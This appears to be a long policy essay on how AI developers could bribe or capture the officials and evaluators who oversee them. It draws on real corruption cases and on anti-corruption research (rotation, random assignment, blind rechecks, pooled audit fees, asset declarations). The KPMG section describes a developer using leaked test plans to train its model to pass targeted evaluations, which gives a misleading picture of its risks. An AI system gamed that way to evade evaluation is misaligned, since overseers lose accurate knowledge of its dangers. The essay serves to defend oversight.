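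Despite the story about the wine boxes, Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave* lists tender-rigging and membership of a structured criminal group as accusations against both officials, but no bribery offence. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* lists bribing public officials among the accusations against Agasi. A court could therefore find that the officials rigged tenders without deciding whether anyone paid them.

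Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), an article by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, explains how the rigging could have worked. To set a tender's ceiling price, officials asked several companies what the job should cost and averaged the answers. The same companies then bid for the contract. In a hypothetical case, if a job cost €1 million and three friendly companies all said €3 million, a winning bid of €2.9 million would look like a saving for the state.

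Prosecutors also believe that officials declared tenders secret to keep competitors out, because only companies with a security certificate could then take part. One tender for the Civil Aviation Authority required the contractor's staff to have security clearance, although neither the data nor the site was classified. A corrupt official who oversees AI could do the same. Some tests of frontier models concern cyberattacks or weapons, so an agency often has good reasons to classify a testing contract, and the official could use those reasons as an excuse to exclude every evaluator but one.

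Agasi founded EA Solutions in September 2023 with €10 of capital. By the end of that year it had reported revenue of about €2.4 million, of which 95.7% was profit. Prosecutors suspect that the company existed only on paper and was used to pass money from Beqiraj's company to Agasi. They found hardly any purchases in its books apart from a car worth €280,000. EA Solutions had filed its accounts with the national business register, so an auditor who routinely compared contractors' profit margins could have noticed its unusual margin early.

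A competitor, Gerond Meçe, did notice that something was wrong. His technology company offered lower prices and appealed against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. On 12 August 2025, men posing as state investigators abducted him. According to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, they used a car with a police siren, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the appeals. They released him after he agreed.

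SPAK suspects that the group profiting from the tenders organised the abduction. It also accuses Erion Ismaili, the deputy director for crime investigation at the Tirana police, of belonging to the group. Tirana Times reports that the authorities suspended him and banned him from leaving the country.

Like many competitors, Meçe had the expertise and motive to expose the scheme, but the people he accused knew he had filed the appeals. An AI developer that complained about a rival's suspiciously quick approval would be just as easy to identify, though it would presumably have more reason to fear a hostile regulator than kidnapping.

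Agasi, Karçanaj and Delibashi all deny the accusations, according to Proto Thema. The agency, the government and the prime minister's office did not answer OCCRP's questions, 24 Ore reports. French authorities arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026 after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught Agasi on 26 August, after about eight months on the run. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. As of August, prosecutors had not indicted anyone. By November, Karçanaj was required to report to prosecutors.

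OCCRP found that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case isn't evidence that the chatbot is corrupt, but it does raise the question of who controls such a system. The government has promised that human officials will make the final decisions and that auditors will be able to check the process, but it has not fully explained how Diella will assess bids. Erjon Curraj, a digital government expert interviewed by OCCRP, pointed out that even an advanced AI system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and verify its results. A company that bribed those people might not need to bribe the officials running each tender.

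### The intelligence chief and the suspected leak

Prosecutors later extended the investigation to Vlora Hyseni, who had led Albania's State Intelligence Service since April 2023. On 21 September 2026 a special court ordered her house arrest and suspended her from public duties, according to Mesazhi's *Mbetet në fuqi masa “arrest në shtëpi” ndaj ish-shefes së Shërbimit Informativ*. Prosecutors suspected her of disclosing secret information and of helping Agasi while he was a fugitive. The president then dismissed her.

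According to Newsit's *Αλβανία*, which relays the broadcaster Report TV, investigators' main evidence is nine pages containing classified information, found in Agasi's car on 22 July, and more than 500 messages and calls between him and Hyseni from late June until his arrest. Hyseni reportedly admits the contact but says she had recruited Agasi as an informant. When prosecutors questioned her on 18 September, she reportedly could not immediately explain how the pages had left the service, and promised a confidential written answer.

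Agasi's reported explanations conflict. According to Report TV, he told investigators that he had left the pages in the car for them to find. But his lawyer, Maksim Haxhia, said in an interview that Agasi denies that there were any documents in the car and that he met Hyseni regularly. Arbëria TV's *Flet avokati i tij* (2026) also quotes Haxhia's complaint that constant leaks to the media have made it almost impossible to defend his client. The complaint has some basis, since much of what the public knows about this evidence comes from such leaks.

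The case became one of suspected bribery on 30 October, when prosecutors added accusations of corruption and money laundering. They had found notes about bank transfers in Agasi's office, according to Tv Klan's *SPAK gjen ‘gjurmët’ e 500 mijë eurove* (2026). Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) adds that investigators traced the money partly by examining phones. Companies linked to Agasi allegedly made two transfers of €250,000 each to a German company linked to one of Hyseni's brothers. A third transfer, of €450,000 to a company linked to another brother, was cancelled, reportedly because that company was bankrupt.

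Prosecutors argue that even the cancelled transfer could show that Agasi promised a bribe and that Hyseni accepted the promise. *SPAK zgjeron hetimet, dyshohet se Vlora Hyseni i transferoi 450 mijë euro* reports that the payment order described the money as a loan. A genuine loan should have a contract, a repayment schedule and a business reason. Investigators questioned two people about the company that sent the money, and both said they did not know the German companies' representatives.

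The dates make the exchange harder to prove. The company cancelled the €450,000 transfer on 27 February 2024, and the two completed transfers followed in March. The reported messages date from the summer of 2026, more than two years later. Prosecutors would have to show either that Hyseni was already passing on secrets in 2024 or that the payments were meant to secure her help later. Her reported defence, that Agasi was an informant, might explain the messages but not the payments to her brother's company.

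According to Albeu's *Helped Ergys Agasi with secret information*, the appeal court upheld her house arrest in early November, and she can still appeal to the High Court. House arrest is not a finding of guilt. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors are also considering organised crime charges.

If the accusations are true, Agasi paid for information, so none of Hyseni's official decisions needed to look suspicious. An AI overseer who sold advance notice of an investigation would be just as hard to spot.

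### China's chip fund and Tsinghua Unigroup

China's main state fund for the chip industry, usually called the Big Fund, has invested in chipmakers since 2014. Its managers have great power over which companies get state capital. In July 2022 the Communist Party's discipline commission announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments.

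Such announcements typically refer to suspected serious violations of discipline or law, a phrase that can cover bribery, embezzlement and other offences. An announcement doesn't prove that anyone paid for an investment decision. One of these cases counts as a proven bribe only if a court verdict names the offence of accepting bribes.

The best-known verdict from the same wave of investigations was for embezzlement and other offenses, not bribery. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced Zhao Weiguo, who had been chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a large chip group in which Tsinghua University held a majority stake. He received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which usually becomes life imprisonment. The court found that he had embezzled state property worth about 470 million yuan ($65 million), steered profitable business to relatives and friends, which cost the state about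 890 million yuan, and harmed the interests of a listed company.

Chinese law treats embezzlement and accepting bribes as separate offences, but English-language reports often call both "corruption". The difference matters for detection because a bribe comes from someone who wants something from the official, and it may pass through accounts that the official's employer never sees. An executive who overpays a friend's company leaves evidence in his own company's books, where an auditor can compare the prices with those of other suppliers.

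Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in November 2020 and then went through a court-supervised restructuring, which gave outsiders a reason to examine its finances. That probably helped expose Zhao, although the authorities have not published a full account of how the investigation began. A healthy company would have faced less scrutiny. The head of a well-funded state AI project could overpay a friend for computing power for years, and a search for bribes would not find these overpayments because nobody bribed him.

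### The World Liberty Financial stake and chips for the UAE

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of January 2026 that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company that the families of President Donald Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff helped found. Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. The president's son Eric reportedly signed the agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before his father took office. Half of the money was due immediately, including $187 million for Trump family entities.

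In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a plan for a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The previous administration had restricted such exports, partly because it feared the technology would reach China.

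Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, regard this sequence of events as corrupt. Tahnoon wanted chips that only the US government could release. His investment vehicle agreed to pay a very large sum to a business partly owned by the incoming president's family. Within months, the new administration had reversed the policy that kept him from getting the chips. The public did not learn of the deal for a year. The critics argue that a foreign official should never have such a financial relationship with a president's family, even if nobody mentioned chips during the sale.

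World Liberty rejects this account. It says it sold the stake because the deal was good for the company, that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale, and that the investment gave nobody influence over government policy. The White House says Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children, that he has no conflict of interest, and that he acts only in the interest of the American public. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the family's business.

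World Liberty does not dispute the sale, and the chip approvals are public. The claim that one was exchanged for the other is an inference from the payment's size and secrecy, the people involved and the order of events. Timing alone does not prove an exchange, because a wealthy investor with many interests often buys something shortly before a government decision that benefits him. When the reports appeared, no prosecutor had brought charges over the sale.

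The administration may have had other reasons for approving the chips. It wanted other countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology, and the UAE had promised enormous investments in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi company with no reported stake in World Liberty. This suggests the approval may have been part of a wider Gulf policy. Critics could reply that the Trump family's company has business partners in Saudi Arabia too.

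Evidence from inside the process would be more informative than the dates. Investigators could check whether officials overrode their own licensing experts, whether G42 got better terms than comparable buyers, and whether anyone negotiating the investment also discussed chips. They could also check whether independent investors would have paid a similar price at the time. The buyer paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, which values the company at about $1.02 billion. If independent investors would have paid about the same, the purchase looks more like an ordinary investment. If they would have paid less, the excess could have been a gift, although that still wouldn't show what the buyer received in return.

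Even a strong suspicion would be hard to take to court. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court said that prosecutors in a bribery case may use public records to show what a president did and present evidence of what he received for it. They may not use his private records, or those of his advisers, to examine the official act itself, so the messages most likely to confirm or refute an exchange might be inadmissible.

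### KPMG and the inspectors' secret lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It reviews only a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until shortly before an inspection, so the firm can't prepare those files specially. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in these inspections and wanted better results.

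In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and he brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits chosen for inspection that year. Cynthia Holder, who was still at the PCAOB, gave him more information before joining KPMG herself. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then passed on the selections for 2016 and 2017 while hoping for a job at KPMG. In one voicemail he told Holder that he had "the grocery list". KPMG staff used the information to review the selected audits again before the inspectors arrived.

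Wada never got the job. An investigator would have found no unexplained money in his bank account, but his job application and telephone records linked him directly to KPMG.

The scheme came to light in early 2017 because a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the secret list and reported it within the firm. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed six people, five of them partners. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over the scheme and over cheating on internal training exams.

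Prosecutors charged the individuals with fraud, arguing that they had stolen the regulator's confidential information. In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, and others pleaded guilty. But in December 2022 an appeals court held in a different case that a regulator's confidential plans are generally not "property" under the fraud statutes. The convictions of Wada and Middendorf were overturned because of that ruling, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2023. The case failed because the fraud statutes did not cover what happened, not because anyone found that the inspection lists had stayed secret.

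The PCAOB case is probably the closest parallel to the position of private AI evaluators. Like the PCAOB, which is a nonprofit corporation, these evaluators are not government agencies. They have confidential test plans, and many of their staff are skilled enough to work for the developers they assess. A developer that knew which dangerous capabilities an evaluator would test could train its model to refuse those requests. The evaluator's report would then describe the test results accurately but give a misleading picture of the model. Comparing the report with the raw results would not reveal the problem, because nobody would have falsified them.

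### Lamine Diack and the concealed doping cases

Lamine Diack was president of the international athletics federation from 1999 to 2015. The federation both promoted the sport and policed doping. One of its tools was the biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over time that can reveal doping without a positive drug test. A suspicious passport led to a ban only if the federation pursued the case.

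In September 2020 a Paris court convicted Diack of corruption and breach of trust. It found that he took part in a scheme that collected about €3.45 million from 23 Russian athletes in return for concealing or delaying their cases, which allowed some of them to compete at the 2012 London Olympics. It also found that he had sought Russian money for a political campaign in Senegal, his home country, while the federation was negotiating with Russian sponsors and broadcasters. The court sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000.

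The court convicted five others along with Diack: his son, his legal adviser, the federation's head of anti-doping, a former federation treasurer and a Russian coach. Several people could normally have stopped the concealment, but those closest to the files took part in it.

The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova helped to expose the scheme after she paid about €450,000 to avoid a ban and was banned anyway in 2014. A company in Singapore refunded her €300,000, which gave investigators a bank record of the secret payment. In December 2014 the German network ARD broadcast a documentary about Russian doping, based partly on testimony from insiders. The World Anti-Doping Agency then set up an independent commission, which passed evidence to the French authorities, who placed Diack under investigation in November 2015.

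Diack appealed his conviction but died in December 2021, before a court heard the appeal, so the judgment against him never became final. The investigation and trial had taken almost five years.

The athletes paid for delay as much as for silence, because they could keep competing while their cases were stalled. An AI company could likewise pay an agency to withhold a dangerous test result until after a release, and the agency could still publish an honest finding later. Diack's case also suggests that taking a bribe for a delay is risky for the official, because the delay eventually ends and a disappointed payer may have kept records of the payment.

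### Comparing the cases

| Case | Payment | Decision or favour | Route of exposure | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKSHI tenders | Alleged kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes | Contracts for favoured companies | Starting point unclear; a competitor's appeals and company accounts are important evidence | No indictments as of August 2026; the accused deny wrongdoing |
| Albania's intelligence chief | Two alleged transfers of €250,000 to a brother's company; a third cancelled | Alleged disclosure of secrets | Documents in a car, notes in an office, telephone records | House arrest upheld in November 2026; no verdict |
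| China's Big Fund | Not established by the 2022 announcements | Possibly investment decisions | Party discipline investigations | Investigation announcements are not bribery verdicts |
| Tsinghua Unigroup | No bribe in Zhao's verdict; he embezzled about 470 million yuan | None bought; he favoured relatives and friends | Investigation after the group's default | Suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other offences |
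| World Liberty Financial | Reported $500 million for a 49% stake | Critics infer chip approvals; the company and White House deny any link | Press investigation | No charges when the reports appeared |
| KPMG and the PCAOB | Jobs and the hope of a job | Secret lists of audits to be inspected | A KPMG partner reported it | Convictions of Wada and Middendorf did not survive; KPMG paid $50 million |
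| Athletics federation | About €3.45 million from 23 athletes | Concealment and delay of doping cases | A dissatisfied payer, insiders and journalists | Diack convicted in 2020; died before his appeal |

This table can include only exposed cases, so it can't show how often bribery happens or how likely investigators are to discover it. It probably overrepresents schemes that went wrong. Meçe kept losing tenders, Shobukhova received the ban she had paid to avoid, and a KPMG partner refused to go along with her colleagues. When everyone who knows about a bribe is satisfied and nobody it harms can recognise the harm, there may be no one with a reason to complain.

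## Dividing and rechecking decisions

An agency can arrange its approvals and inspections so that one bribed overseer can do little and someone outside the deal has a chance to notice the bribe. Researchers have tested several such arrangements on village road builders, mayors, factory auditors and laboratory volunteers, but apparently not yet on AI overseers.

### Several signatures

Suppose a developer must bribe five officials to get a model approved. Each approach carries a 10% chance of exposure, perhaps because the official reports it. The chance that all five stay secret is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 41%. In the earlier example of a release worth $208 million, raising the detection probability from 10% to 41% would cut the penalty needed to remove the developer's gain from about $1.9 billion to about $300 million. The cost of the five bribes,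 about $10 million in total, would lower the required penalty a little further.

This calculation assumes that the five risks are independent. Officials who trained together, belong to the same political faction or hope to work for the same company may well react alike, and may be reluctant to report each other. A common superior is a bigger problem, because if one director decides all five officials' promotions, the developer can bribe the director, who then tells the others to sign. The table shows how much protection this removes if the subordinates obey.

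| Signatures needed | Chance of exposure if the signers are independent | If there is a 50% chance that one superior controls them all | If one superior certainly controls them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |

Two signers from separate institutions, with different people deciding their careers, may therefore protect a decision better than five from the same office.

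Requiring all five to agree also makes a release easier to block, because a rival that wants a delay has to bribe only one of them. If a majority decides, the developer and the rival must each bribe three, and each faces a 27% chance of exposure.

Laboratory experiments are less encouraging than the arithmetic. Anti-corruption guides call joint approval the four-eyes principle, because at least two people have to look at each decision. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* describes three experiments on it. Two found that joint decisions increased corruption. The third, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), applied the principle to the people offering bribes, and found that it reduced bribes when people played repeatedly but made no difference when they played once. That result is more relevant to a company's controls over its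 own payments than to joint approval by officials.

In one of the experiments that found more corruption, participants' chat messages were mostly about individual profit, even though pursuing it harmed society. An agency could ask each signer to record a conclusion before seeing anyone else's. The agency can't stop colleagues from talking, but it would at least have a record of anyone who changed their mind.

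Adding signers also causes more delay, and each signer may check less carefully because they assume someone else has checked. It also means more people learn secrets. If each person who knows how a model could help build a weapon has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five people and 18% with ten. Perhaps some signers could see only the results and the reasons for them, while a smaller group sees the dangerous details.

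### Drawing names and cases at random

Random assignment keeps a briber from seeking out the most corruptible overseer. Suppose an agency has 20 qualified evaluators and two of them would take a bribe. A developer that can pick its own evaluator needs to find only one of those two. If the agency draws a name at random just before the work starts, the chance of getting a corruptible evaluator is one in ten. If it draws two people who must both agree, the chance that both are corruptible is one in 190.

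Brazil has used lotteries to decide which local governments to audit. By February 2015 its comptroller's office, the CGU, had audited the use of federal money in 1,949 municipalities, which it chose in public draws held alongside the national lottery. For each one it also randomly selected the projects to inspect, such as the construction of a particular school, and sent 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. Auditors who found clear evidence of corruption outside those projects had to ask the central office for a new inspection order. This rule probably makes it harder for a corrupt auditor to steer an inspection, but it also delays legitimate investigations.

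The CGU drew some municipalities more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares places it was auditing for the first time with places it had audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Corruption also fell by 7.5% in neighbouring municipalities with local media, presumably because their mayors heard about the audit. Avis and colleagues estimate that, including such effects, audits saved about R$567,000 a year in an average municipality that received R$15 million. Their model of mayors' behaviour attributes 72% of the reduction to the fear of legal consequences, so a similar lottery might achieve much less where prosecutors ignore what auditors find.

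The effect on appointed officials seems weaker. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that after the same audits, bureaucrats improved only their managerial practices in the short run, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. Most public overseers of AI are also appointed, so they may respond more like these bureaucrats than like mayors who need votes.

Even a chance of being audited can reduce waste and corruption. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The effects of predictable audits may not last as long. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate audits, reports released just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

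Random assignment can put the wrong expert on a case, such as a specialist in cyberattacks judging whether a model helps with biological weapons. An AI agency would therefore have to draw names within each speciality, which might leave only two or three candidates. A developer could narrow the list further by claiming that the strictest evaluators have conflicts of interest. The agency should settle such objections before the draw and record who raised them.

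### Moving people before relationships form

A company can't sue an official who takes its bribe and does nothing in return. It has to trust her, or rely on her wanting the next bribe. Rotating officials makes both harder, because companies keep having to deal with someone new. Customs administrations, for example, move staff between offices at regular intervals, as U4 describes.

Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* tested rotation with a laboratory game in which pairs of potential bribers and officials either stayed together or changed at random every round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the bribes and the number of harmful decisions they led to. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found a likely reason. In both countries, participants who played officials were more likely to keep a stranger's bribe without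 returning the favour. Germans who played firms seemed to expect this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

Rotation can still help when officials have committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that such officials accepted fewer bribes under rotation, although the share of firms offering them did not change.

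These experiments probably apply more to long relationships, such as a licensing officer who handles the same exporter for years, than to a single very valuable approval. A developer that needs only one approval could avoid the problem of trust by paying afterwards or by promising a job that starts next year.

The main drawback of rotation is lost expertise. A new evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's internal tools, and won't have been there when the company made promises after its last incident. Outside assessors' placements at OpenAI already last only six weeks to four months, so shortening them could leave little time for the assessment itself. A team of three could replace one member at a time, though the newcomer would then learn the job from colleagues who may already be too close to the company.

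### Written reasons

If an official has to write down why she approved a model, a corrupt approval is harder to pass off as a matter of judgement. Her record should list the evidence she relied on, the tests she skipped and anyone who asked her to change a draft. She should also have to explain any missed deadline, since a rival of the developer may have paid for the delay. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for a US government AI project, which would have to make a positive case for a model's safety at formal checkpoints before continuing.

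Evidence from Indonesia suggests that poor records can be a sign of theft. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money. He had government auditors tell a randomly chosen group of villages that they would certainly inspect the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. To measure corruption separately from the auditors, he had engineers dig samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, while other staff checked local prices and wages. He treated the difference between the estimated cost and the villages' reported spending as missing money.

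About 28% of the road spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, and about 19% in villages with one. Olken estimates that the guaranteed audit reduced the missing share by about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method. In villages whose paperwork the auditors rated one standard deviation better, the missing share was 5.5 percentage points lower. The auditors' ratings of the physical construction were not clearly related to the missing share.

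However, the paperwork rarely proved a crime. Auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as incomplete receipts or tenders that nobody had put in writing. Olken thinks this may explain why so much money was still missing when an audit was certain. An AI agency would get stronger evidence by requiring statements that someone could later prove false. "Testing was adequate" is almost impossible to disprove, but logs showing 40 attempts would disprove "we made 400 attempts on the version dated 3 March".

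Officials may also shift to forms of corruption that nobody checks. In the audited villages, the auditors did not check hiring, and relatives of project officials got more of the jobs. Olken suggests that this replaced stealing, though officials may also have hired relatives because they expected them to work harder.

Writing out reasons takes time, and officials may learn to copy standard paragraphs between files. A detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous would also be valuable to a spy, so the agency may need to keep a restricted version and publish a shorter one.

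### Repeating a sample of the work

In a blind recheck, a second team repeats an evaluation without knowing what the original team concluded. Suppose an agency rechecks 20% of its findings and a recheck has a 70% chance of revealing a false one. Each false finding then has a 14% chance of being discovered. If an evaluator falsifies ten findings and the chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one will be discovered.

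That works well for an inspector who visits hundreds of factories. AI agencies make far fewer decisions, and a developer may need to corrupt only one. For the most powerful models, rechecking every release would make more sense, with only a random sample of the tests repeated to save money. Neither the developer nor the original evaluators should know beforehand which tests will be repeated. The KPMG case shows how valuable that information can be to the company under inspection.

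A recheck can also be corrupt, so the second team should have a different employer and superior from the first, and its members shouldn't be hoping for work from the developer.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can get a lenient report without paying anything that looks like a bribe, by hiring an auditor known to be lenient. This happened on a large scale in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire certified auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

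Gujarat's rules already included several safeguards. Each audit team had to have four members with relevant qualifications and renew its certification every two years, and it could lose that certification for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

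The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These colleges could not compete for the audits they were checking.
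- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' reports also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

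The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Plants under the new rules reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

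Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not test it on a separate random group. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could still secretly pay its assigned auditor. Rechecks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because they would still need plants to rehire them.

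The pool needs an administrator, who then has power over every auditor's income. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves. A permanent system would probably need a government body or an independent trust to do this, and a company could still get a lenient auditor by bribing the person who runs the draw. Holding the draw in public and paying auditors on a fixed scale would give that person less influence to sell.

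### Repeating an AI safety finding

The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment. An AI evaluation is harder to repeat, because the developer controls the model and can change it overnight. To repeat a safety finding, a second team would need:

- the same version of the model, with a digital fingerprint of its files so that the developer can't substitute another one;
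- the same settings, including the instructions given to the model, its tools, its safety filters and the computing time allowed for each attempt;
- complete logs, including failed and abandoned attempts, in storage that neither the developer nor the original evaluators can edit;
- the test questions and scoring rules;
- some new questions of similar difficulty, in case the developer trained the model on the original ones.

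To keep the recheck blind, the team should run its own tests before it reads the original logs and conclusions. The team could learn from the logs alone that an evaluator left out a bad result, but not how the model would have done on a test nobody ran.

Two honest teams may still disagree. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A team that makes 20 attempts has a 12% chance of seeing no successes. Another team might give the model better instructions, better tools or more time. The teams might also score a half-finished answer differently, or agree on every result but disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

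Most disagreements between an evaluation and its recheck will probably be innocent. If one evaluation in 100 is corrupt, and a recheck contradicts an honest evaluation 10% of the time and a corrupt one 70% of the time, rechecking all 100 would produce, on average, about ten disagreements with honest evaluations and 0.7 with the corrupt one. Only about one disagreement in 15 would involve corruption. An agency that treated every disagreement as a sign of bribery would mostly accuse honest people, and evaluators might start choosing whatever answer they expected the second team to give.

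Olken dealt with a similar problem. Some sand and gravel always disappears during honest construction, so he built four short test roads to estimate how much. An AI agency could do the same by giving several teams a test model in which its own staff had planted a dangerous ability. The spread of the teams' results would show how much honest evaluators normally disagree.

The direction of the errors is also informative, because random mistakes should sometimes help the developer and sometimes hurt it. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, mostly erred in favour of the plants. If one evaluator's results repeatedly favour the same company, or fall just below the level that would require extra safeguards, someone should look more closely. The explanation may still be innocent, such as a cautious method that misses the same abilities every time.

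Rechecks take a lot of time and staff, and the proposed American AI Security Act would give the NSA at most 60 days for a whole review. Two teams could work at the same time, but the agency would need twice as many experts and would have to trust twice as many people with the model.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett recommends that developers have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. This would make it harder for managers to hide problems from directors, but Schuett warns that senior management could capture the team. The team would also still be part of the company it audits.

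Schuett considers an auditor external if it isn't part of the company it audits. He notes that other researchers instead look at whether the two have a contract. METR would be an internal auditor under that definition when a developer commissions its work. The contract seems the better guide to the risk of bribery, since an evaluator with its own office and staff can still depend on a developer for its next job.

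Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project separate the people who estimate the risk of catastrophe from those who manage it. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's leaders, the internal auditors and the risk-monitoring team, so bribing one recipient would not be enough to suppress a report. But if all three ultimately answer to the same government, they may have a common superior, which makes extra signatures much less useful.

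In 2026, the leading AI developers still have much of the control over their evaluators that polluting plants in Gujarat had over their auditors, since Anthropic pays for at least one of its outside evaluations and OpenAI reportedly approves many of the individual assessors. Limiting evaluators' shareholdings in developers and other business with them would not stop evaluators from worrying that a developer won't invite them back.

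A common pool could remove that worry. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and an independent body could assign evaluators at random, pay them fixed fees and commission the rechecks. The difficulty is finding enough evaluators. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were in the market, whereas OpenAI's assessment programme began with four. With so few candidates, a developer could befriend them all, and random assignment would then matter little to it.

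## Monitoring officials' money, gifts and contacts

Where random assignment gives little protection, an agency can still require overseers to declare their money, gifts and contacts, and it can check those declarations against records that other people keep. Governments have monitored politicians, tax officials and intelligence officers this way for decades, with mixed results.

### What to declare, and how to check it

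An asset declaration is an official's periodic statement of income, property, debts and interests. Ukraine has one of the most extensive systems. Its officials declare their own and their relatives' cash, cryptocurrency, precious metals and foreign property, and the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) checks the declarations. For 2025, officials and their families declared 3,904 properties abroad, according to NACP's *Cash in 90 currencies of the world, real estate abroad* (2026). Relatives owned more than half of these properties, which a form covering only the officials' own assets would have missed.

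An AI overseer's declaration should probably cover:

- income, savings, property, debts and large purchases;
- shares, options or promises of shares in AI developers and their suppliers, with the date and the price paid;
- the same details for a spouse or partner, children and anyone else in the household;
- trusts and companies that any of these people control or benefit from;
- homes and cars that they regularly use but don't own;
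- outside jobs, consultancies and research grants.

The price an evaluator paid for her shares matters because a developer could sell her $500,000 of stock for $50,000. If the disclosure form covered only what she owned, she could fill it out accurately without revealing the discount.

Ukrainian officials file financial declarations every year between January and March, and again when they leave office. Senior US officials also have to report most share trades within 45 days. Annual filing would miss many AI evaluators, since some placements at OpenAI last only six weeks. These evaluators would need to file at the start and end of each assignment, and perhaps for two or three years afterwards in case a reward is delayed.

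Checking usually starts with software that compares each declaration with tax, property, vehicle and company registers. If something doesn't match, or the official's job is especially sensitive, an investigator can examine bank records where the law allows it. The investigator then calculates:

unexplained money = increase in net worth + spending − lawful income after tax.

A large positive result needs an explanation, such as an inheritance. Investigators should also look for officials who claim to have more money than they do, because they could later pass off a bribe as money they already had. NACP suspects a former Supreme Court judge of overstating his bank balances by more than 4.9 million hryvnias (about $110,000), though its announcement doesn't give a motive.

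### Gifts, meetings and job talks

A gift register records who gave what to whom, its value, and whether the official kept it. US federal employees may generally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time, and no more than $50 a year, from a source affected by their work. An AI agency's register should also include benefits without an obvious price, such as computing credits or early access to a model.

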